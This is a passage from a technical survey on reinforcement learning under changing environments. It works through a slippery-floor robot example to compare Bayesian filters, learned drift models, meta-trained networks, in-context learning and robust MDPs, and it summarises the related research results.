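$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 1.8^{18} \times 0.2^{2} \approx 675,$$

so $P(\text{dry})$ is 0.9985. For the second robot, the prediction step pulls the belief back towards 0.5 after every observation. During a long run of clean steps, the pull and the evidence come into balance, and the belief on which the robot acts never rises above about 0.96. The floor now turns wet and the robots start to slip.

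| Slips in a row | $P(\text{dry})$ before the next step, fixed floor | $P(\text{dry})$ before the next step, 2% switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.801 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.154 (turns careful) |
| 4 | 0.519 | |
| 5 | 0.178 (turns careful) | |

The gap between three slips and five would widen on a longer drive. After 180 clean steps and 20 slips, ten times as many of each, the first robot would need 46 slips in a row to turn careful. The second would still need three, as long as its recent steps had been clean. The second robot's belief also depends on the order of events. If the two slips in the original drive had come at the end, its belief would be 0.448 and one more slip would make it careful. The first robot's belief would be 0.9985 in either order.

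Once the robots switch to careful steps, they get no more evidence. The first robot's belief stays at 0.178, so it never takes another fast step, even if the floor dries a minute later. The second robot's belief drifts back towards 0.5 and passes the threshold after 16 careful steps, and the robot then tries a fast one. If it slips, it waits another 19 steps before the next test. Information has no value under the one-step rule, so the robot runs these tests only because the drift law moves its belief. A robot that planned ahead might test sooner, although what it learned would also go out of date.

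This flexibility is a disadvantage for the second robot when the floor is dry and stays dry. Three slips in a row then have probability 0.001, compared with 0.00001 for five, so it has more false alarms. After each one it takes at least 16 careful steps, each earning 1.1 less than a fast step would, for a total loss of at least 17.6. The first robot has false alarms much less often, but after one it loses 1.1 on every later step.

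*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys agents that adapt through their recent history while their policy stays fixed. It lists recovery time after a change and sensitivity to stale context among the things to measure. The fixed-floor robot does badly on both. But even a robot with the right drift law loses some reward at each switch, because it can recognise the switch only from its consequences. Ren and colleagues put a lower bound on this loss relative to an agent that sees the context. The bound is a discounted sum of how much worse the agent's action was than the right one at each switch it misidentifies.

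### Switches, random drift and changes between episodes

The floor example is a hidden-mode model, the kind that Choi and colleagues introduced for lifts and traffic lights. The agent's belief is a short list of probabilities, which it can update exactly and which can shift from one mode to another within a few observations. The model handles gradual change poorly. If the floor gets slowly wetter over an hour, a model with only "dry" and "wet" modes has to represent this as jumps between the two.

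A continuous parameter can instead follow a random walk, moving by a small random amount at each step. Suppose the robot measures the floor's friction with an error of standard deviation 1, and the friction changes between readings by a random amount of standard deviation 0.1. If the error and the change are both Gaussian, the prediction step adds 0.01 to the variance of the belief and each reading reduces it. The two effects balance when the belief's standard deviation after a reading is about 0.31. If the friction were fixed, this standard deviation would keep falling towards zero. At the balance point, each reading moves the estimate by about 10% of the difference between the reading and the prediction.

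This filter follows slow changes well but lags after sudden ones. If the friction jumps, the estimate takes about seven readings to cover half the distance to the new value, however large the jump. The random-walk law gives a large jump almost no probability, so the filter treats the first surprising readings mostly as noise. The switching filter reacts faster because its drift law includes jumps.

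If the parameter changes only between episodes, the agent needs to predict it only once per episode, at the start, and can then use the ordinary update for a fixed parameter. This is much simpler, but it depends on the environment not changing during an episode. If a floor gets wet halfway through a crossing, a robot using this model is in the same position as the first robot above until the crossing ends.

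Any drift law must spread its probability over all the paths it allows, which reduces performance by an amount that depends on the number of paths.

### Learning the drift law from experience

In the floor example, the designer supplied the kernels and the drift law. Xie and colleagues built a method called LILAC (Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic) that learns both, for the case in which the parameter changes between episodes. It extends soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a network that estimates the value of actions, and that favours policies with some randomness. Each episode $i$ has a hidden vector $z^i$, and LILAC goes through the following cycle:

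1. Before the episode, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from one input to the next) predicts $z^i$ from the vectors that LILAC inferred for earlier episodes. This network is the learned drift model.
2. The policy receives the predicted $z^i$ as an extra input next to the state, and acts on that one prediction for the whole episode.
3. When the episode is over, an inference network reads the full record of states, actions and rewards, and outputs a Gaussian distribution $q(z^i \mid \tau^i)$, where $\tau^i$ stands for that record.
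4. The record goes into a store of past episodes, from which LILAC draws batches to train all the networks. In training, the policy gets the inferred $z^i$ instead of the predicted one.

The inference and drift networks learn by maximising the average, over vectors sampled from $q$, of

$$\sum_i \Bigl[\, \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t; z^i) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z^i \mid \tau^i)\,\|\,p(z^i \mid z^{i-1})\bigr) \Bigr].$$

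The first term favours vectors from which a decoder network can reconstruct the episode's transitions and rewards. The second penalises differences between the inferred distribution and the one the drift model predicted. This trains the drift model to predict the next vector and discourages inferences that change erratically between episodes. The policy takes $z$ as an input, so after the environment has changed, it can still learn from old episodes how to act at other values of $z$.

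This is the two-step filter with a whole episode as its time step. A LILAC robot that crossed the floor once a day would guess in the morning whether the floor was wet and keep that guess all day, however often it slipped. It would also act on a single guess rather than a belief over the possibilities, so it could not compute the value of a test. Xie and colleagues suggest updating $z$ during the episode as a natural extension.

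They tested LILAC in simulation, on four kinds of environment with five sets of changes:

| Task | What changes | How it changes with episode $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching for an unseen target | Target position | Around a circle, 0.5 radians per episode |
| Half-Cheetah, a running body | Target speed | $1.5 + 1.5\sin(0.5i)$ |
| Half-Cheetah with wind | Target speed and wind force | As above, with a force of $10 + 10\sin(0.2i)$ |
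| Minitaur, a four-legged robot | Body mass | $1 + 0.75\sin(0.3i)$ |
| Open world, collecting food pellets | Wind and the strength of each action | Sines and cosines, changing every 100 steps |

Xie and colleagues used three baselines: soft actor-critic without the hidden vector; SLAC, which models hidden variables but not how they change between episodes; and PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from newly collected data. For the arm and Half-Cheetah, they also trained an oracle that was given the true goal. They ran every method with three random seeds.

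LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than the three baselines in every task. Soft actor-critic and PPO learned one average behaviour for all conditions. SLAC had to infer the conditions from the first steps of each episode and mostly failed, and its returns rose and fell with the cycle. Xie and colleagues then moved the arm's target by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians per episode and found that LILAC did about equally well at every speed. When the target stood still, LILAC matched soft actor-critic. It did somewhat worse with a moving target, which they think was probably because its predictions were imprecise.

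However, every changing quantity in these tests followed a fixed sine or cosine with no noise. At 0.2 radians per episode the target completes a circle in about 31 episodes, and at 0.8 in about eight, so the agent passes through nearly the same conditions many times during training. Performance does not depend on speed, which is good evidence that the recurrent network can learn to extrapolate a cycle, but little evidence about how it would handle random drift or a target that moves somewhere new. The parameter also stayed fixed within each episode. In the open world, which has no episodes, the agent still knew when the changes came.

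The sine tasks also show why the network's memory matters. A target speed of 1.5 occurs twice in each cycle, once as the speed rises and once as it falls, so the current value alone does not determine the next one. The simple law $p(z' \mid z)$ in the definition of the dynamic-parameter MDP gives the same prediction in both cases unless $z$ includes whether the speed is rising or falling. LILAC's recurrent network can retain this information from earlier episodes.

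### When the number of contexts is unknown

Ren and colleagues go back to discrete contexts, but they let the context change without warning during an episode and require the designer to supply only an upper bound $K$ on the number of contexts. The agent learns a neural network for the dynamics of each context and a matrix $R$ of the probabilities of switching between contexts.

With $K = 20$ and two real contexts, a flexible model could easily split the data among all 20. Ren and colleagues discourage this with a prior called a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process. The first context gets a random share of the probability, the second gets a random share of what is left, and so on, so later contexts tend to get very little. These shares set the expected switching probabilities from every context, so all rows of $R$ favour the same few contexts. A "sticky" term raises the probability of staying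 in the current context, because without it the model could fit noise as constant switching.

The prior makes superfluous contexts rare but does not remove them. A second procedure, which Ren and colleagues call distillation, computes how often the switching process would visit each context in the long run and deletes those below a threshold. If subscript 1 marks the contexts to keep and subscript 2 those to delete, the new switching matrix is

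$$\hat R = R_{11} + R_{12}\,(I - R_{22})^{-1} R_{21} .$$

The second term adds up the probability of leaving the kept contexts, spending any number of steps among the deleted ones, and coming back. The rows of $\hat R$ still sum to one, and the kept contexts keep their relative long-run frequencies.

In Ren and colleagues' first test, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, while the context multiplies the force of each action by 1 or $-1$. With the stick-breaking prior and up to $K = 5$ contexts, the model found the two real ones, whereas fitting by maximum likelihood without a prior got stuck on a wrong solution. When they varied $K$, the third most common context, which should not exist, had a long-run probability below 0.01 for every $K$ from 4 to 10, and of about 0.01 to 0.02 at $K = 20$. Overestimating the number of contexts therefore seems to do little harm.

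When the second context reversed the force, soft actor-critic with the learned belief scored 85.4 on average, about the same as an agent that saw the true context (84.5). An earlier method that assumes the context stays fixed while the agent carries out a plan scored 3.5, and a recurrent network trained with PPO scored $-0.2$. The recurrent network did much better when the second context only weakened the force. Its internal estimate of the context hardly responded to the switches, and Ren and colleagues conclude that it had learned an average correction. Such a correction works if both contexts require similar actions but fails if they require opposite ones.

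When the force was halved in one context, the paper's own model merged the two contexts into one. It still solved the task, because pushing the cart in the same direction works in both. The method therefore finds only as many contexts as matter for prediction at the chosen threshold, which may be fewer than the true number. On a simulated drone whose motors changed strength, the two versions of the method earned rewards of 28.4 and 32.3, compared with 36.1 with the true context and $-0.8$ with no context information.

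These experiments used three seeds and few contexts, and the context could not change again for several steps after each switch. This delay slightly violates the Markov assumption, which is evidence that the method is robust, but it also gives the agent time to recognise the new context. The upper bound $K$ applies to contexts in the training data. The agent can learn a new context later without retraining the whole model, but Ren and colleagues have not automated this, and the agent would first have to detect that none of its existing contexts fits.

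### Recent work on continuous drift

Feng and colleagues study a context that changes at every step according to a law $p(c_t \mid c_{t-1})$. They prove that four consecutive observations, from $t-2$ to $t+1$, are enough to identify the distribution of $c_t$ given those observations, up to a relabelling of the contexts that loses no information. The context itself can still be uncertain after four observations. A robot that slips once in four fast steps is still very unsure about the floor, but it can learn from many such windows how unsure it should be.

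The theorem requires different contexts to produce observably different behaviour. A robot that takes only careful steps violates this condition. Feng and colleagues call their assumptions mild and check them in simulated locomotion with changing wind, where the context affects every movement. The fourth observation is also not yet available to an agent acting at time $t$. Their planner, Ada-Diffuser, therefore generates future states and actions itself, alternating between this and revising its estimate of the context. They report improvements across 23 settings in eight environments.

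An agent may also cope with continuous drift without inferring the parameter. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, built a task close to the running example, in which an agent walks through four rooms on a slippery floor. A random action sometimes replaces the agent's choice, with a probability that follows a noisy sine wave. In their other tasks, the mass of a simulated walking body changes every ten episodes. They also used sine waves that do not repeat and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes, which drift at random but tend to return to an average.

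Chua and colleagues found that methods that protect what a network has already learned did better than methods that keep it adaptable, for example by resetting some of its weights. The best method kept several versions of the network's predictions about the future, some changing quickly and some slowly, and pulled each version towards those that change at the most similar speeds. Early work on continual learning had also stressed protection, while more recent studies turned to adaptability and mostly tested it on separate tasks, single tasks or abrupt changes. One likely reason for the result is that gradual drift often returns to conditions the agent has met before, as Chua and colleagues note of their own set-up, so old knowledge becomes useful again. The result may not hold for drift that never returns to earlier conditions.

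The same filtering idea applies when the goal drifts and the dynamics stay fixed. In Bui and Huynh's *BECON* (2026), the hidden quantities are a user's preferences and a safety budget. At each step, both move part of the way towards a newly drawn value. The agent receives a stated version of them, which may be noisy or out of date, and combines it with what it infers from recent rewards and costs. It relies more on the stated version when it is unsure of its inference.

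### When the agent's own actions move the parameter

The drift laws in LILAC and in Ren and colleagues' model are autonomous, meaning that the next parameter depends on the current one and not on what the agent does. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, argues that in many real applications change comes both from outside causes and from the agent's own behaviour, and that few papers treat this mixed case. One of its examples is an agent whose behaviour changes how another learning agent acts.

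The filter needs only the change that Choi and colleagues mention, a drift law $D(\theta' \mid \theta, a)$ that depends on the action the agent has just taken. Planning changes more, because an action now affects the parameter's future values as well as the reward and the agent's information. A fast step might be the best choice on a dry floor and the best way to find out whether the floor is dry, but still be a mistake if it splashes water onto the floor.

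The bigger problem arises when the agent fits an autonomous law to data from a system that its actions affect. If the policy that collected the data chose action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \theta)$ when the parameter was $\theta$, the fitted law approaches the average

$$\bar D(\theta' \mid \theta) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \theta)\, D(\theta' \mid \theta, a) .$$

This average predicts one step of drift correctly as long as the agent keeps the same policy. If the policy changes, the average changes too, and the fitted law is out of date even though the environment's rules have not changed.

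Suppose that a fast step makes a dry floor wet with probability 0.05 and a careful step never does, while a wet floor dries with probability 0.05 after either kind of step. A robot that took fast and careful steps equally often, whether the floor was wet or dry, would estimate that a dry floor gets wet with probability 0.025. It would then predict that if it always took fast steps, the floor would be wet a third of the time and it would earn $1.6 \times 2/3 = 1.07$ per step. The floor would actually be wet half the time, and the robot would earn 0.8 per step.

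*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* gives a starker example. A robot completes a daily task by walking, which earns 8, or by running, which earns 10 but wears out its motors and lowers the next day's returns from both. If each run lowers them by 1%, an agent with an autonomous drift law sees its returns fall by 1% a day and attributes this to outside causes. Running still earns more than walking on any given day, so the agent runs every day and earns about 634 over 100 days, compared with the 800 it would have earned by walking every day.

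The agent's law predicts a fall of 1% a day, which is exactly what happens, so checking prediction error would not reveal the mistake. The agent could detect it only by sometimes walking and comparing the following days. The law would also give the agent wrong forecasts if it were considering a change of policy. It predicts that the return from walking will keep falling, but the fall would stop as soon as the robot stopped running.

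That paper's method, OPEN, forecasts a policy's returns directly instead of inferring the hidden parameter. It first estimates the return the policy would have had in each past episode by giving more weight to actions the policy favours. It then corrects the trend in these estimates, because a different policy was in use when the environment changed between episodes, and extrapolates the corrected trend. OPEN requires the earlier policies to have tried the relevant actions often enough. It also requires the distribution of the policy's next return to depend only on its recent returns and the policy in use, according to a fixed rule.

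One could instead treat the whole history as a single long run of a fixed POMDP with the enlarged state $(s,\theta)$. But according to the paper, standard methods for such long runs assume the agent can always return to every state, and a health service, for example, cannot go back to an earlier year to try another treatment. In the paper's experiments, OPEN often predicted future returns better than earlier methods, even when the drift did not depend on the agent's actions. OPEN evaluates a given policy but does not search for a better one.

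## How do meta-trained networks learn to make the inference?

The filters described so far have explicit parts: a prior, a kernel for each value of the hidden parameter, and a drift law. LILAC learns much of this from data, but its designers still gave it separate networks for inference and drift. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), the designer trains a network on many environments so that it adapts quickly to a new one. The network may have none of these explicit parts and no component labelled as a belief, but under certain conditions its predictions still approach those of Bayes' rule.

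### Why training on prediction leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose a designer simulates many floors, 30% of them dry and 70% wet. The robot takes a series of fast steps on each, and before every step a network predicts the probability of a slip. Nobody tells the network which kind of floor the robot is on, or that there are two kinds. In 1,000 runs, about 620 begin with a clean step, and about 202 of those have a slip on the second step. The best prediction after a clean first step is therefore $202/620 = 0.326$. Bayes' rule gives the same number. The clean step raises $P(\text{dry})$ from 0.3 to 0.435, so the probability of a slip on the next step is $0.435 \times 0.1 + 0.565 \times 0.5 = 0.326$. A network that learns the right frequency after every possible history makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who knows both kernels and the prior.

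Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, set out the general argument for the log loss, which charges a predictor $-\log p$ when it gave probability $p$ to what then happened. Each round of training draws an environment $\tau$ with probability $\psi(\tau)$, generates a sequence $x_{1:n}$ from it, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. Because the network never sees $\tau$, its data come from the mixture

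$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,\tau(x_{1:n}).$$

If the network gives the sequence probability $\rho(x_{1:n})$, its expected loss exceeds that of the mixture by

$$\sum_{x_{1:n}} \xi(x_{1:n})\,\bigl[\log \xi(x_{1:n}) - \log \rho(x_{1:n})\bigr].$$

This difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which is never negative and is zero only if $\rho = \xi$, so the mixture is the unique best predictor. It predicts the next observation by averaging the environments' predictions, each weighted by that environment's posterior probability. The prior is $\psi$, the frequencies with which the designer drew the training environments.

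A trained network approaches this ideal only if some setting of its weights represents the mixture predictor and training finds that setting. Genewein and colleagues call the first condition realizability, which here refers to the network's capacity, not to whether the prior includes the truth. Meeting it requires memory as well as size. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model that ignores earlier observations cannot in general converge to the mixture, however many parameters it has. The argument doesn't show that training will find the right weights.

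The third condition is that the test data come from the same mixture as the training data, because training rarely penalises errors that follow rare histories. On the oily floor, where a fast step slips with probability 0.8, 20 slips in a row occur about once in 87 runs. In the training runs above they occur about once in 1.5 million, so even a very bad prediction after 20 slips adds almost nothing to the training loss. An exact Bayesian would at least conclude that the floor was wet, but the log-loss argument doesn't guarantee that the network would.

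Genewein and colleagues note that the argument extends from predictions to decisions. Among all policies with memory, the one with the highest average return over the training environments is the Bayes-optimal policy for the prior $\psi$. This policy may be harder to find through training, though. On the two-step trip with $P(\text{dry}) = 0.3$, the best plan starts with a fast step and earns 1.102, while two careful steps earn 1.0. If training changes only the first step of the careful policy, the return falls to 0.98, because the fast step raises the return only when the second step depends on its outcome. A method that makes small improvements to the policy can therefore get stuck on two careful steps.

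### Where the prior sits in three designs

Duan and colleagues' RL² (2016) uses a recurrent network as the policy. At each step, the network receives the current observation and the previous action and reward, updates its hidden state (a running memory), and outputs an action. The hidden state carries over between episodes in the same environment and resets when a new environment begins. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over its whole time in an environment, so a step that yields little reward but reveals what the floor is like can still be worth taking. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes.

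The prior in RL² is spread through the network's weights, which determine how the policy acts before it has any evidence and how much each observation changes its behaviour. To find out what probability the network implicitly assigns to "wet", one would have to feed it histories and observe its actions.

VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps an explicit belief. A recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution $q(m \mid \tau_{:t})$ over a hidden vector $m$, where $\tau_{:t}$ is the history up to step $t$. The policy receives this mean and variance next to the state, so it can act differently when the belief is uncertain. A decoder trains the encoder by predicting the transitions and rewards of the whole run, past and future, from samples of $m$. As in LILAC, the objective rewards good predictions and subtracts a penalty,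 here

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(m \mid \tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\bigr),$$

which discourages the belief from moving further in one step than the new evidence warrants.

VariBAD has an explicit prior, a standard Gaussian over $m$ before the first step. But the Gaussian carries no information about floors until the decoder has learned which values of $m$ correspond to dry floors and which to wet ones. The Gaussian and the decoder together define the prior over environments, and the decoder is learned from the training environments.

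Finn and colleagues' model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML (2017), adapts by changing the weights. In a new environment the agent collects some experience $\tau$ and takes one or a few gradient steps from its starting weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \tau),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on that experience and $\alpha$ is the step size. Meta-training chooses $\theta$ so that the loss is low *after* this update, on average over the training environments.

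A simple case shows how the starting weights act as a prior. Suppose the robot has a starting estimate $\theta$ of the floor's friction and takes $n$ readings with mean $\bar x$. One gradient step on half the mean squared error gives $\theta' = (1-\alpha)\theta + \alpha\bar x$. If $\alpha = n/(n+k)$, this is the same estimate a Bayesian would compute from a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$ and worth $k$ readings. With five readings, a step size of 0.5 matches a prior worth five readings. With 20 readings, the same prior would need a step size of 0.8, but the step size stays at 0.5 unless the designer changes it. The match is exact only in simple models like this one, and the update returns a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty.

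In their usual form, all three designs treat the environment as fixed while the agent adapts to it. A network with memory can also learn to handle changes if the training environments change during a run.

### Sequences with hidden switches

Genewein and colleagues tested whether networks could learn to make this inference from sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Each sequence was divided into segments with a constant probability of a one. They drew each probability from a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1. The networks received the symbols but no signal marking where one segment ended and the next began. In an earlier comparison, Mikulik and colleagues (2020) had reset the networks' memory at each boundary, which made the task much easier.

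This problem is useful because exact Bayesian predictions are feasible to compute for some switching rules. Within a segment, the comparators predict a one with probability $(c + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$ after $c$ ones in $n$ symbols. An oracle that knows where the switches are restarts this count at each switch, whereas partition tree weighting (PTW) has to infer their locations. PTW's prior puts a switch at the midpoint of the sequence with probability ½ and, if there is one, applies the same rule recursively to each half. For 256 symbols, this gives four switches on average. Another method, LIN, averages over every possible division into segments, under a prior in which a switch becomes less likely the longer the current segment has lasted.

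Genewein and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps), versions of both with an extra stack memory, and a transformer, which can access every earlier symbol directly. They trained each one from ten random starting points and measured its total extra log loss on 10,000 sequences, relative to a predictor given the true probability in every segment.

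| Switches in training and test | Exact comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At regular intervals | Oracle that knows the switches | The networks quite reliably learned the timing and matched the oracle |
| By repeated halving | PTW | The best run of each network was near-optimal, though the plain recurrent network was slightly worse |
| Less likely as a segment lasts | LIN | Every network matched LIN almost exactly in all ten runs |
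| After segments of uniformly random length | None known | The networks did better than LIN, which is not optimal here |

Genewein and colleagues plot the gaps but give no figures for them in the text. On the halving data, some starting points led to worse predictors than others, so convergence cannot be taken for granted. As the last row shows, training lets a designer use any switching rule they can simulate, even if nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the exact inference.

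The networks also learned the faults of their priors. On segments of uniformly random length, networks trained on LIN data did about as well as exact LIN. Networks trained on the halving data did slightly better than exact PTW, but those that matched PTW most closely seemed the least robust.

Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. All of them predicted less well as the sequences got longer, though the two LSTM versions declined least. In one sequence of 512 symbols with no switches, the LSTM's predictions were worst around steps 128 and 384. Step 128 was the most likely place for a switch in its training data, and 384 is a multiple of 128. The LSTM still predicted as if a switch might come where its training sequences had tended to have one. The transformer predicted poorly after step 256, where its training sequences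 had ended. Some of the decline across all the networks comes from the prior, because the halving rule puts switches in different places when the sequence is longer.

### Adapting through the input history

In-context reinforcement learning applies the same idea to transformers and other sequence models. A network with fixed weights receives its past observations, actions and rewards as input, and its actions improve as this history grows. "Context" here means the input history, not the hidden parameter. RL² already worked this way with a recurrent network. Many newer methods train on stored histories instead of by trial and error. In algorithm distillation, for example, the network learns to predict the actions another learning algorithm took throughout its training, so the network reproduces the improvement as well as the final behaviour.

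Another approach labels each stored history with the action that an expert who knows the environment would take. By the log-loss argument, the network's output then approaches the average of the expert's actions over the environments that fit the history. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* gives this formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\pi(a \mid s, h) = \int \pi^*_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(\theta \mid h)\, d\theta ,$$

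where $h$ is the history and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for an agent that knows $\theta$. The survey reads it as a form of Bayes-adaptive control, but it is closer to posterior sampling with a fresh draw at every step. It therefore shares that method's weakness on the two-step floor, where it barely beats two careful steps. The expert already knows the floor and never tests it, so the labels contain no examples of testing.

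### When old history misleads

The survey computes the belief $b(\theta \mid h)$ by multiplying the likelihoods of all the transitions in the history, which assumes that a single value of $\theta$ produced them. This is right only if the environment hasn't changed. A network trained on floors that never changed during a run will approximate the fixed-floor robot of the previous section, which responded more slowly the longer its history was. The survey calls this failure context inertia. It also describes stale imitation, in which a network copies behaviour that earned high rewards before the change. For example, a robot with this failure would copy the fast steps it took before the rain, because they are the most rewarding part of its history.

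Discarding old data does not always work either. If the floor alternates between dry and wet, evidence from an earlier dry spell becomes useful again when the floor dries. The survey therefore recommends testing whether an agent can discard old experience when it stops being useful and recall it when it becomes useful again. Many benchmarks test neither ability because they change the environment only between episodes, so the agent never has to deal with a history that mixes two environments.

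Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers on such mixed histories. Each sequence had 30 input-output pairs. One linear rule produced the outputs up to a hidden change point, and an independently drawn rule produced the rest. The change came at a random step between 10 and 20 in training, and always at step 12 in the test. The test errors are averages over 5,000 sequences.

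The transformer's errors closely followed those of the exact Bayesian average over possible change points. Just after the change, they rose to almost ten times the baseline because the network was still applying the old rule. The errors of a version that was given the change point in advance returned only to about the baseline, because it stopped using the old rule but had no data on the new one. The network without this information needed several more observations to recover. It also predicted less accurately before the change, because it had to allow for a change that might already have happened. The 2% switching filter in the previous section has the same drawback, which appears as false alarms.

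How a learner should use old data depends on how the environments before and after a change are related. In another test, the second rule was roughly the first with its sign reversed. A transformer given the change point closely matched a Bayesian method that used this relationship, so it had learned to reuse the old data instead of discarding them.

To track gradual drift, a network needs to give old observations less weight. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analyse one mechanism for this, gated linear attention. Ordinary linear attention keeps a running sum over past observations. The gated version multiplies that sum by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before adding each new observation. With $\lambda = 0.9$, an observation from 20 steps ago has about 12% of the weight of a new one. Qin and colleagues prove that gating lowers both training and test error when the rule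 to be predicted drifts as $w_i = \gamma w_{i-1} + e_i$, where $e_i$ is random noise and $\gamma$ is at most 1. Their analysis uses a single $\lambda$ for all observations, so the network discounts old observations at a constant rate. If that rate suits slow drift, the network will lag after a sudden change, as the random-walk filter does.

### A regret guarantee for transformers

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how much reward a transformer loses when the environment changes. They use dynamic regret, which compares the agent's expected reward in each round with the best reward available in that round, so the standard of comparison changes with the environment. Over $T$ rounds, the bound is of order

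$$\min\left\{\sqrt{JT},\; \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $J$ is one more than the number of changes, and $\Delta$ adds up the largest change in any reward from each round to the next. With four changes in 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{JT}$ is about 224, or 0.022 per round if we ignore constants and logarithms. If the rewards keep changing by a similar amount in every round, $\Delta$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound no longer shows that the average loss shrinks.

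Chen and colleagues show that a transformer can achieve this guarantee by reproducing MASTER, a method by Wei and Luo (2021) that already has it. MASTER runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm on time windows of different lengths and restarts when its tests detect a change. The guarantee therefore needs no prior over environments or drift laws, unlike the log-loss argument.

It does assume that the rewards are bounded and the number of actions is finite. The underlying algorithm must give suitably optimistic and accurate reward estimates while the environment is nearly stable. There must also be a transformer that matches that algorithm's action probabilities to within a small error $\varepsilon$ on the log scale. Chen and colleagues admit that this assumption may look strong, but earlier work had proved it for two standard algorithms. Finally, training must find the best weights in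 a finite class.

The bound above also requires at least on the order of $T^3\log T$ training histories and an $\varepsilon$ of at most $T^{-3}$. For 200 rounds, ignoring the unknown constant, that is about 42 million histories. The construction's hidden layers would have a width of order $T^4 \log T$, or about 12 billion units. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models are trained at scales that readily meet the requirements, but no practical network is anywhere near that wide. The theorem is better evidence that a transformer can represent a good strategy for changing environments than that ordinary training will find one.

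Their experiments used much less data. They trained a 16-layer transformer on bandit problems with ten actions per round, where the reward depended linearly on 32 features of the action plus noise. They compared it with LinUCB, which picks the action with the highest plausible reward, and Thompson sampling, each with and without MASTER. In the first test, rewards lay between 0 and 1 for most of the 1,000 rounds but jumped to between 3 and 4 in two stretches of about 50 rounds. In the second, a cosine wave multiplied the rewards, so good actions periodically became bad ones. The training waves had periods of 200, 100, 67 and 50 rounds, with 100,000 samples for each.

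The transformer did about as well as the other methods, and sometimes better, both in the first test and on an unseen wave with a period of 56 rounds, which lies between two of the training values. It lost its advantage on a wave with a period of 40 rounds, which is faster than any in training. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because the training data contained too few fast changes. The theorem makes no assumption about how the training environments change, but its proof assumes the trained network is close to the expert after every history, including those that training never produced. The result at 40 rounds suggests that this assumption can fail in practice.

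### The prior in the simulator

The choice of training environments sets the prior of a network trained to predict or to earn reward. The share of wet floors in the simulator becomes the prior probability of "wet", and the range of slip rates becomes the prior's support. The drift law comes from how often the floor changes during a run and whether the robot's steps affect it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes what an agent learns across its training tasks as the prior for each new task.

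Designers often make these choices without writing them down as probabilities. Dudley and colleagues gave one of their networks no information about the change point, but it still behaved as if the change would come between steps 10 and 20, because every training sequence had changed in that range. The range is set in the program that generated the data, not in the network's code.

Training data chosen for a good reason can also give the network a poor prior. Suppose that one floor in ten is wet, but the designer makes half the simulated floors wet so that the network gets enough practice on both. If each floor stays the same throughout a run, a network that learns these data perfectly starts with $P(\text{wet}) = 0.5$ instead of 0.1. After a slip on the first fast step, this rises to 0.833, above the one-step threshold of 0.6875, so a robot that maximises its next reward switches to careful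 steps. With the correct prior, the same slip would raise $P(\text{wet})$ only to 0.357, and the robot would take another fast step. Careful steps give no evidence about the floor, so the robot trained on the balanced data stays careful for the rest of the run, even if the floor is dry.

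## Does a hidden-parameter model cover more than a fixed uncertainty set?

A robust design and a hidden-parameter model both start from a family of kernels that the designer writes down. The robust design guarantees a minimum reward over that family, while the hidden-parameter model adds probabilities and lets the agent react to evidence. If both use the same family, the hidden-parameter model covers no additional environments, and its higher rewards come from acting less cautiously in the same environments. It can still cover more in practice, because a wide family usually reduces an adaptive agent's reward less than a robust agent's.

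### Drift that a robust design already covers

A robust MDP can be seen as a game in which an adversary picks the kernel. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) studies adversaries who may pick a new kernel at every step based on the whole history. The adversary may pick after seeing the agent's current state and action, after seeing only the state, or before seeing either. In the first two cases, Grand-Clément proves that some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal, so there is "no value in learning", and that the adversary can do no better against this policy than to keep one kernel throughout. The same holds in the third case if the uncertainty set is rectangular.

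Suppose the slip probability of a fast step can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 and can change at every step. The adversary's best choice is always 0.5, so the robust policy is still to step carefully and earn a reward of 0.5. This guarantee holds if rain comes at noon or the floor alternates between dry and wet. It also holds if the robot's own fast steps splash water onto the floor, because the adversary can respond to what the robot does.

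A hidden-mode model of the same dry and wet floors, with a switching probability strictly between 0 and 1, gives positive probability to every sequence of "dry" and "wet". There are $2^{1000}$ such sequences over 1,000 steps, and the robust guarantee already holds for all of them. The guarantee also holds for slip rates between the dry and wet values and for floors that respond to the robot, neither of which this hidden-mode model includes.

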